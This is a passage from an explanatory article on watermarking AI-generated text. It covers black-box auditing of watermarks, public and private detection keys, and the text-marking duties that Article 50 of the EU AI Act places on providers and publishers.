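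An estate agent accused because of the supplier's watermark has to trust the supplier's test. Nemecek and colleagues raise the same objection to the large providers, since people can dispute a match only through the company that reported it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a provider uses one key for all customers or a separate key for each. The supplier could ask an auditor to inspect its keys and repeat its tests.

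Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, describe a way for an auditor to test for a mark without seeing the key. The service gives the auditor a switch that turns the watermark on and off, and the auditor then does the following:

1. Collect pairs of marked and unmarked replies to the same prompts.
2. Train a small language model to tell them apart.
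3. Compare the disputed text with both groups, using the trained model's internal representation of each text and measures of how predictable the wording is.
4. Combine these comparisons into one score and set the threshold on a large set of unmarked texts.

The auditor doesn't need to know how the watermark works, so in principle the supplier could offer such a switch for a selection scheme. The marked samples would be expensive, since each costs as much as a marked listing. If every customer had a separate key, the auditor would also need samples for each key. The auditor can't check which key produced the samples, so the method depends on the service being honest about them.

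A public detector would let anyone test a text. Fairoze and colleagues' signature scheme allows this, but needs very long texts. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes a simpler arrangement with two keys, in which the provider publishes one and keeps the other private. It finds that a public detector helps attackers remove marks only when they make few edits. It also finds that a public detector makes forgery easier, but that testing with the private key exposes many of the forgeries. The supplier could adapt this by using the public key to choose every other sentence and the private key to choose the rest. Each key would then mark only half the sentences, so the public test would need longer listings.

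Someone who finds a text of unknown origin still has to check with each provider separately. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the firms that signed the EU's code of practice have no shared detector.

### Who must mark text under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificially generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to TIMEWELL (2026). In November, Anthropic extended its watermark to three more models, including Sonnet 4.6.

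About 190 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signatories can use watermarking as one way to mark content, and they commit to providing detection.

The duty may also cover a firm that builds its own product on somebody else's model. The owner of a small EU game whose scenes come from Gemini asked on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The owner asked because they understood point 74 of the Commission's guidelines to mean that the firm had to mark the text itself unless it could rely on the model provider's marking. The estate agents' supplier seems to be in the same position. If its tool only corrects the agents' own drafts, the supplier may not have to mark them, because the Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing.

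The agents who publish the listings have a narrower duty. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, publishers must disclose AI-generated text only if it informs the public on certain matters of public interest. Even then, they need not disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. An ordinary property listing probably falls outside this rule.

A selection watermark could meet the supplier's marking duty, since the duty is to make the text recognisable by software, however the mark was made. But a mark that only the supplier can check would hardly make the text detectable to others, so the supplier would have to offer some form of detection. The Act also requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A scheme that chooses among ten complete replies and detects fewer than 10% of marked replies would be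 hard to defend under that standard. Whether a regulator would accept a stronger selection scheme is untested.

Relying on the provider's mark is much cheaper than selection. A supplier that uses a recent Claude model already has a mark, and one that uses OpenAI's models can switch it on where OpenAI offers it. Selection is then useful only for showing which service or customer a text came from, which the Act doesn't require.

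No commercial service is publicly known to watermark its text by selection. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* lists deployed watermarks, including those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and all of them act on each token. These providers have the logits and would gain little from generating 50 times as much text. A customer could be using selection without announcing it, and someone without the key would probably not notice from a single text.
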